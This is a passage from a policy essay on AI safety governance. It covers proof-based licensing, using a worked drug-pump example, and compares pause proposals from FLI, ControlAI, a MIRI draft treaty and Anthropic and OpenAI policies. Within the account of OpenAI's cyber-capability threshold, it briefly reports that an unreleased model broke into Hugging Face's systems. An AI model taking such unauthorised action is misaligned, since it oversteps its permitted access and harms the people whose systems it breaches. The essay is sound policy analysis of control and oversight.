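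If the scale shows 50 kilograms, the patient may weigh as little as 45, so the hourly limit is 450 milligrams. Because the pump may deliver 5% too much, the gatekeeper must refuse any rate above 450/1.05, or about 428 milligrams an hour. The developer files a proof certificate showing that the gatekeeper's code does this calculation correctly for every possible reading and never lets a higher rate through. The proof doesn't involve the language model, which may propose any rate.

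An official can check much of this in one day. A small trusted program verifies the proof. The official reads the one-line specification and uses attestation to confirm that the hospital's machine runs the code the proof covers. Engineers can then test a sample of the scales and pumps.

Checking the assumptions takes longer. The office grants a trial licence for 100 hospitals, where a nurse approves every change, and after a year nobody has found a scale or pump outside its limits. By the 3/n rule, the chance of such a fault is below 3% per hospital per year, with 95% confidence. Suppose doctors estimate that one fault in 100 would seriously injure a patient. The upper bound on the risk is then 3% × 1%, or three in 10,000, which is three times the legal limit. The office refuses a full licence even though the proof is valid. The developer could extend the trial until it has 300 hospital-years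 without a fault, or add a second scale.

The doctors' estimate of one in 100 is a judgement, and if the true figure is one in ten, even the longer trial isn't enough. The office also has to decide whether nurses will remain as careful once they trust the system, and whether the specification covers the right dangers. A dose well below the limit could harm a patient with failing kidneys. A pump that delivers nothing satisfies the specification, though the patient may need the drug to survive. The office might therefore require a minimum dose, exclude patients with kidney disease, and make the licence expire after two years.

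Suppose the same developer applies to release the underlying language model to the public. People could use it for almost anything, not just a known list of wards and pumps, so nobody can write a world model that covers every use or formally define the harms. The developer files a safety case made up mostly of test results and arguments about its safeguards. Officials can repeat the tests, hire red-teamers and inspect the company's security, but any figure for the chance of a catastrophe will be an expert's estimate. An office that insisted on a guarantee could approve the model inside the gatekeeper but would have to refuse it for general release.

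### Would a standard nobody can meet amount to a ban?

If the law required developers to prove a limit on catastrophic risk before releasing a general-purpose model, no current frontier model could qualify. Russell attributes this to the technology rather than the regulator. People wouldn't let an airline carry passengers in an aircraft that nobody knew how to make safe, however useful it might be.

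This reply is reasonable if the danger is as great as Russell thinks. But anyone who supports such a rule should defend it as a ban, with all the drawbacks of a ban, instead of presenting it as an ordinary licence. Even standards that companies can meet have drawbacks. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching the American market each year fell by more than half after the 1962 law. Fewer new drugs also appeared in other countries during this period, so the law probably wasn't the only cause. Some of the missing drugs wouldn't have worked, but patients waited longer for some that did.

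A licensing office could avoid most of this by asking for the strongest evidence available for each kind of use. It would require a proof for the pump's gatekeeper, a long test record for a simple controller and a safety case for a chatbot. But the most capable systems would then be licensed on the weakest evidence. Aguirre's tiers are meant to prevent that, but they include a ban on systems in the top tier.

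### Who would benefit, and who could judge?

Licensing can protect large companies from competition. A $20 million application would be 0.2% of the budget of a company that spends $10 billion, but 20% of the budget of one that spends $100 million. Large companies can also influence the rules. Anthropic and OpenAI helped to shape the New York and Illinois laws, according to the journalist Rebecca Kern, quoted by Broadband Breakfast, and federal rules modelled on those laws would meet less resistance from the industry.

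Legislators usually respond by exempting smaller companies, as the FRONTIER Act does with its spending thresholds. A small developer of a frontier model wouldn't need a verifier, but would still be subject to emergency orders. This protects competition, but a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large one's. Public world models and specifications would be a better remedy. If a hospital regulator published a checked model of drug pumps, a start-up could use it and pay only for its own proof.

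Regulators may also lack the expertise to judge an application. A Cato Institute analysis describes a bill that would put the federal government's AI testing centre in charge of licensed verifiers and raise the centre's budget to $100 million a year, which the institute thinks would leave a generous margin. But a developer that only just meets the FRONTIER Act's highest spending threshold spends over $3 billion a year on AI, about 33 times as much, and could offer experts much better pay.

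Fathom proposes a market of private verifiers that compete to improve their methods and lose their licences if their work proves unreliable. This might attract more talent than a government agency can, but the threat of losing a licence is a weak deterrent when the first serious failure is a catastrophe. Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, people harmed in a catastrophe could sue the verifier only for wilful misconduct. A company that chooses its own verifier may also prefer a lenient one. ARI (2026) proposes that the government itself examine each developer, testing models and inspecting safety practices. The 737 MAX is a warning against delegating this work, since the American aviation regulator had left much of the checking to Boeing's own employees.

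Proofs would reduce the expertise an official needs, because a trusted checker can verify a proof that the official doesn't understand. But the official would still need engineers who understand pumps or power grids to judge the proof's assumptions. For a general-purpose model, there may be no such experts to hire.

### False comfort from a valid proof

A certificate of proven safety could reassure people more than it should. In *Spec-Harness*, Misu, Lopes and colleagues found that over a fifth of the verifier-accepted specifications they collected set no condition on the program's output. A licensing office that accepted any valid proof would approve programs with specifications like these, and applicants would soon learn to file the weakest specification that passes.

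To fix this, the regulator could write the specification, or at least test it. Before looking at a proof, the pump office could collect 1,000 settings that doctors know to be dangerous and check that the specification rejects each one. This would quickly expose a missing minimum dose. It wouldn't expose a danger that no doctor has thought of, so hospitals would still have to report injuries after approval. The licence should also state what it assumes, for example "no overdose if the scale and pump stay within these limits" rather than just "proved safe", so that nurses know what to check.

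### Models that no licence can reach

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that define a trained model, for anyone to download and run. A regulator can shut down an online service by revoking its licence, but it can't recall a file that thousands of people have copied. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would also cover modified versions of a suspended model and later models trained largely on its outputs. But an order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them, so it probably wouldn't apply to someone who downloaded the model a year earlier and works alone.

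A country can regulate foreign developers more easily if they want to sell there. A foreign manufacturer needs FDA approval to sell drugs to Americans, even though the FDA doesn't control factories abroad. The EU's AI Act applies the same principle to AI. This approach gives large companies a strong reason to comply, but it does little about a foreign government that trains a model for its own use or a developer that publishes weights for free.

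A licence for training would work better than a licence for release, because frontier training needs large data centres that inspectors can find, and hardware could one day block unlicensed runs from starting. A training licence would still bind only developers in countries that adopt it. A regulator cannot reverse a decision to let a developer publish a model's weights, so it should require stronger evidence for publication than for offering the same model as a service that can be switched off.

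## Pausing until safety can be shown

A pause stops a whole class of AI development at once, rather than judging each application separately as a licensing office does. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI disagree about whether a pause is needed. Some want the extra time it would give, some hope that guarantees will make it unnecessary, and some think development should stop until guarantees exist.

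### Four kinds of pause

A fixed-time pause ends on a set date, so everyone knows what they are agreeing to. But it ends whether or not anyone has made AI safer.

A capability-triggered pause begins when a model reaches a stated level of ability and ends when its developer has strong enough safeguards. It imposes little burden until the danger is close, but it works only if tests detect that level in time.

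A conditional prohibition takes effect immediately and lasts until a stated condition is met, such as a proof or a scientific consensus. Its length depends largely on who decides whether the condition has been met.

A permanent ban has no conditions for lifting it. Governments agreed to one in 1995, when they outlawed laser weapons designed to blind people. None of the main proposals for AI is permanent in this sense, but a pause would have the same effect if nobody could meet the conditions for ending it.

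### What would end each halt

The best-known fixed-time proposal is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter whose signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. MIT Technology Review's *What's changed since the "pause AI" letter six months ago?* (2023) lists Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio among the signatories. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute said it didn't want to stop all AI research or withdraw products already on the market.

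The signatories wanted laboratories to spend the pause writing shared protocols that would make AI systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". A formal guarantee might have met that standard, but the signatories set the minimum pause in months, so laboratories could have resumed without such a guarantee.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Signatories want the ban to end only when scientists broadly agree that developers will build such AI "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports going ahead.

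A proof could help produce the consensus, but only if scientists accepted its world model and specification. It couldn't supply the public support, because people might reject a superintelligence that every expert considered controllable, for example if they expected to lose their jobs to it. The statement also leaves open who would measure the consensus and whether 70% of experts would be enough.

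*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from the campaign group ControlAI, has three phases. In the first, countries pass laws meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. In the second, they set up international institutions so that the laws survive rivalry between states. In the third, scientists learn to measure intelligence and engineers learn to build AI that is safe by design. The measures are meant to hold for 20 years but do not expire at that point.

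The blogger starship006 (2024) lists the plan's four safety conditions: no AI that improves AI, no AI that can break out of its environment, no "unbounded" AI, and a limit on general intelligence that keeps AI below superhuman level. starship006 objects that these conditions are costly and that the measures needed to meet them would be unpopular. A formal guarantee could help show that an AI can't break out, but it couldn't end the halt by itself because the limit on general intelligence would still apply.

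The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. In a 2026 conference version, they present the treaty as a way to carry out the October statement.

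The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing models, but developers could train them further only up to 10²³ operations. Governments would also prohibit research that makes general-purpose AI more capable.

Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s can perform at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so an unmonitored cluster would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations and about a week to perform 10²². The rule would make secret frontier training very slow, but it wouldn't stop smaller violations.

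The treaty has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving problems and experts agree that methods for aligning superintelligence work. They also suggest requiring strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored development project. A proof might persuade the experts, but it couldn't replace the years-long record. Loosening the treaty would also need the agreement of both the United States and China, initially the only members of its governing council, so either government could keep the halt in place however good the proof was.

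### How company promises have changed

Companies have made their own promises to stop, mostly if their models reach certain capabilities. Anthropic wrote in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, that its safety levels "implicitly" required it to pause training if its safety procedures fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

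Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. It argued that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that without regulation, no company could slow down alone.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, contains two narrower promises to delay. They apply only to models that can automate AI research. A model qualifies only if it can replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation, and is likely to accelerate further.

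If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it promises to delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

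Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, the case that worries people most. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations, but that leaves the decision to the company. A formal guarantee would probably count as a strong argument if it covered the relevant risks, though the policy doesn't require one.

Mowshowitz reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now consider such promises from any laboratory worthless. Anthropic's reasoning about competition is sound but incomplete, because a public promise also puts pressure on rivals to match it. Anthropic gave up that pressure before the situation it feared had arisen.

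OpenAI had promised not to release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk, but in April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that it would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. However, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* from that month required safeguards *during* development once a model reached a critical threshold.

That requirement became important in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that the company's forthcoming model Astra might meet the critical threshold for cybersecurity. Another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical'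 Cyber Threshold* (2026).

This was a real halt to training, so capability-triggered pauses can work to some extent without a law. But OpenAI chose what to stop, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting its framework just as its models approached the thresholds. A later version of Astra was publicly available by December.

On 30 November, Anthropic delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause applies to general release (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), so it is a narrower step than stopping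 a training run. Anthropic's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). That is mild evidence that a short delay needn't be commercially disastrous, but it is not much evidence about the effects of a halt of several years.

### Three views of guarantees and pauses

Omohundro expects any pause to be short and sees it as time to develop safety guarantees. In a comment on his essay with Goldhaber, he says he wants people to start with hardware that can't be broken into and verified software to run on it. *A Narrow Path* applies similar reasoning over a longer timescale, leaving the science of safe AI to its last phase.

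The reasoning is sound only if the pause is long enough and someone pays for the work. The first seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, or two years for a team of ten. Six months would not have been enough to verify even that one small kernel, and operators would still have had to install it. Stopping a training run also doesn't move its budget or engineers to verification.

Dalrymple's original plan for the ARIA programme reflects a second view, that guarantees can make a general pause unnecessary. If gatekeepers let people use powerful AI safely, countries don't have to choose between its benefits and their safety. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* adds that developers can reuse world models and specifications, which spreads the cost of safety over many systems. Outsiders can also audit a guarantee, so it could help parties cooperate even if they don't trust each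 other.

These are good reasons to prefer gatekeepers to a complete halt. But the plan still requires a halt to powerful AI outside gatekeepers, and someone would have to enforce it. ARIA has since lost confidence that countries will agree to this in time.

Omohundro had suggested proving that voting systems and prediction markets work as intended. In a comment on Goldhaber and Omohundro's essay, Wei Dai, who has worked on cryptography, replied that such proofs wouldn't prevent AI from helping someone make a biological weapon, and couldn't see how the agenda was an alternative to pausing. Dai also recalled that cryptographers took decades to formally define much simpler concepts.

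Omohundro answered that these projects were only a first stage, and that later infrastructure might put absolute limits on the world's computing power and on AI that improves itself without control. This answers the charge of low ambition, but he partly concedes the argument, because such limits would be a permanent pause on uncontrolled AI, built into the hardware.

On a third view, a pause should last until safety is guaranteed. Tegmark's proposal to outlaw AGI that lacks quantitative safety bounds comes closest. Aguirre would similarly keep the most powerful systems off limits for now, and would require a guarantee for any AGI that governments allowed. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* includes a related rule for individual systems. Before running an AI, companies would have to demonstrate that it won't use forbidden capabilities. The October statement sets a looser condition,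 because the scientific consensus it requires could rest on evidence other than proof.

If the danger is as great as these supporters think, it makes sense to put the burden of proof on developers, but it is hard to decide which guarantee would count. If a law ended the pause once someone proved that "advanced AI is safe", a developer could submit a proof about one small controller, or choose a specification that nearly any system would meet. A usable condition would have to specify the system, the harms, the highest acceptable risk, the period covered and who approves the world model.

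A government could then lift the pause for one use at a time, starting with well-understood systems such as power grids. This would give developers a reason to work on guarantees, although most of the commercial value would probably be in uses that were still paused.

### Does AI progress make proofs affordable?

If the 2023 pause had lasted, the AI systems that now find long, original proofs would not exist. In 2024, Goldhaber and Omohundro advised people to prepare for future AI tools rather than put most of their effort into building with current ones. They thought that within two years an AI might need only an afternoon to produce, with a proof, the kind of system that took a software team a year. The mathematical proofs of 2026 support their optimism about finding proofs, but not yet their optimism about whole industrial systems.

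Klein and colleagues estimated that building and verifying a second kernel like seL4 would take about eight person-years. At that rate, 1,000 experts would need roughly eight years to produce a thousand components of that size. If AI made each expert ten times as productive, they would finish in less than ten months. If a pause began before AI reached that level, the work would still take about eight years.

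This is a strong argument against having paused in 2023, but a weaker one against pausing now. Under the MIRI treaty, researchers could keep using existing models, including those good at proofs. More capable models would find proofs even faster, but that would do little to speed up the rest of the work, such as measuring the physical world and replacing old equipment.

AI progress also increases the amount that needs checking. In ARIA's May 2026 thesis, Ammann writes that AI agents can produce more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, and that our ability to verify it hasn't kept pace. Suppose we can verify half of all new code today. If the amount of new code triples each year while our capacity to verify it doubles, we will be able to verify only about 15% of it in three years, even though each proof will take less work.

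A selective pause might avoid some of this by stopping general-purpose training while researchers continue to improve AI that finds proofs. The limited mathematical AI that Dalrymple and colleagues described would suit such a rule. The treaty makes exceptions for safe, narrow AI, but its ban on new training methods could still hinder this research. The two kinds of training would also be hard to separate, because today's best proof-finding systems belong to general-purpose model families.

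### Objections to a long halt

Critics worry that nobody will ever meet the condition for ending a halt. The impossibility theorems don't settle this, because they don't rule out verifying systems designed to be verifiable. But requiring proof of lasting safety for an AI that can rewrite itself in any way would probably amount to a permanent ban.

Scher and colleagues reply that experts disagree about how hard alignment is, so governments should prepare for a long halt and shorten it if the problem turns out to be easier. They acknowledge that a halt of about five years might reduce the risk substantially. Their treaty calls for a review conference every three years. Their reply is reasonable for a treaty with several possible exit conditions, but less so for a law that accepts only a proof.

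Secret development is a harder problem. Besides tracking chips, the treaty relies on intelligence agencies, short-notice inspections and protection for whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so inspectors could interview many of them. If a country seems to be building superintelligence anyway, the treaty allows others to sabotage or bomb its data centres as a last resort. That might deter a violator, but it could also start a war over mistaken intelligence.

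Better algorithms would make secret projects easier. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, after a little over four years, a run of 10²² operations could match one that now needs 10²⁴, so developers could reach the level of today's prohibited runs without approval. One invention, the transformer, saved about as much computing as two years of ordinary progress. The treaty therefore restricts research as well as chips, even though research is much harder for inspectors to monitor.

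A halt can therefore become riskier the longer it lasts. Suppose building superintelligence today would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe, and safety research halves that risk every five years. Suppose also that each year of the halt brings a 1% chance that a secret project succeeds, and that any such success has a 20% chance of being catastrophic. After 15 years, the risk from going ahead openly has fallen to about 1.3%, but secret projects have added about 3%, so the total is just over 4%. After 30 years, the total is about 6%, nearly all of it from secret projects. With these made-up numbers, a halt of about 15 years is much better than none, but waiting for near-certainty is a mistake. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders may eventually face this trade-off.

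The draft treaty may also be out of date. It controls training much more tightly than the use of existing models, but Scher and colleagues warn that governments would need more invasive controls on use once AI could substantially automate AI research. METR has since found that AI development at Anthropic is going roughly twice as fast as in previous years, so a treaty signed now might need those controls from the start.

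A country that pauses alone would also help its rivals. Scher and colleagues think an American pause might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Even a joint pause by the United States and China would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up, unless they enforced it worldwide. Supporters of a halt mostly accept this objection to acting alone and conclude that the two countries have to act together.

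Finally, safety research might stall without more advanced models to do it. Scher and colleagues reply that early AGI may not be able to solve the hardest alignment problems quickly, and that people may be unable to trust its work. This reply is convincing for research that people have to judge for themselves, but less so for proofs, because a small checker can verify a proof from an untrusted AI. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI therefore give up more in a pause than other safety researchers do.

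### The politics in late 2026

Public support for a halt is broad, at least in principle. The October statement has 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the signatories include five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and prominent figures from the left and the right. *New statement calls for not building superintelligence* reports that in the organisers' own polling, 64% agreed with the statement and 5% preferred the status quo. Support might be much lower for an actual treaty that could lead to higher prices or military strikes, which a question about waiting for safety doesn't mention.

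Another proposal would slow development rather than stop it. In July, six researchers, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, published a plan to develop superintelligence over perhaps a decade rather than a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Persuasion's *Time for a global moratorium on superintelligence* instead argues for an American ban and an international agreement soon, because monitoring may become impossible once superintelligence needs fewer chips.

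Even Anthropic, a leading developer, now wants governments to be able to intervene. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the danger depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong. Johnson reports that Anthropic also urged federal pauses in AI training, which fits its view that no company can safely stop alone. But its draft bill from October would have let the government suspend a model only through a court, a much narrower power than a general pause.

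The American government has shown little interest in a pause. In November President Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026). That appears to rule out a binding halt for now, although Trump has also said that AI's "bad elements" need careful management.

Talks with China have produced modest results. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. In its account,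 China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) notes that no written statement from the talks mentioned this. None of these reported commitments limits the training of more powerful models.

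LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* suggests what a stronger agreement might require. China would agree to ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In return, the United States would stop trying to hold back Chinese AI and let China buy chips on equal terms. The proposal would allow Chinese systems to catch up with American ones or overtake them, since neither country is likely to sign an agreement that leaves the other ahead. This seems realistic about what China would want, but Congress is moving in the opposite direction, with new measures to track advanced chips sent abroad and keep them out of China.
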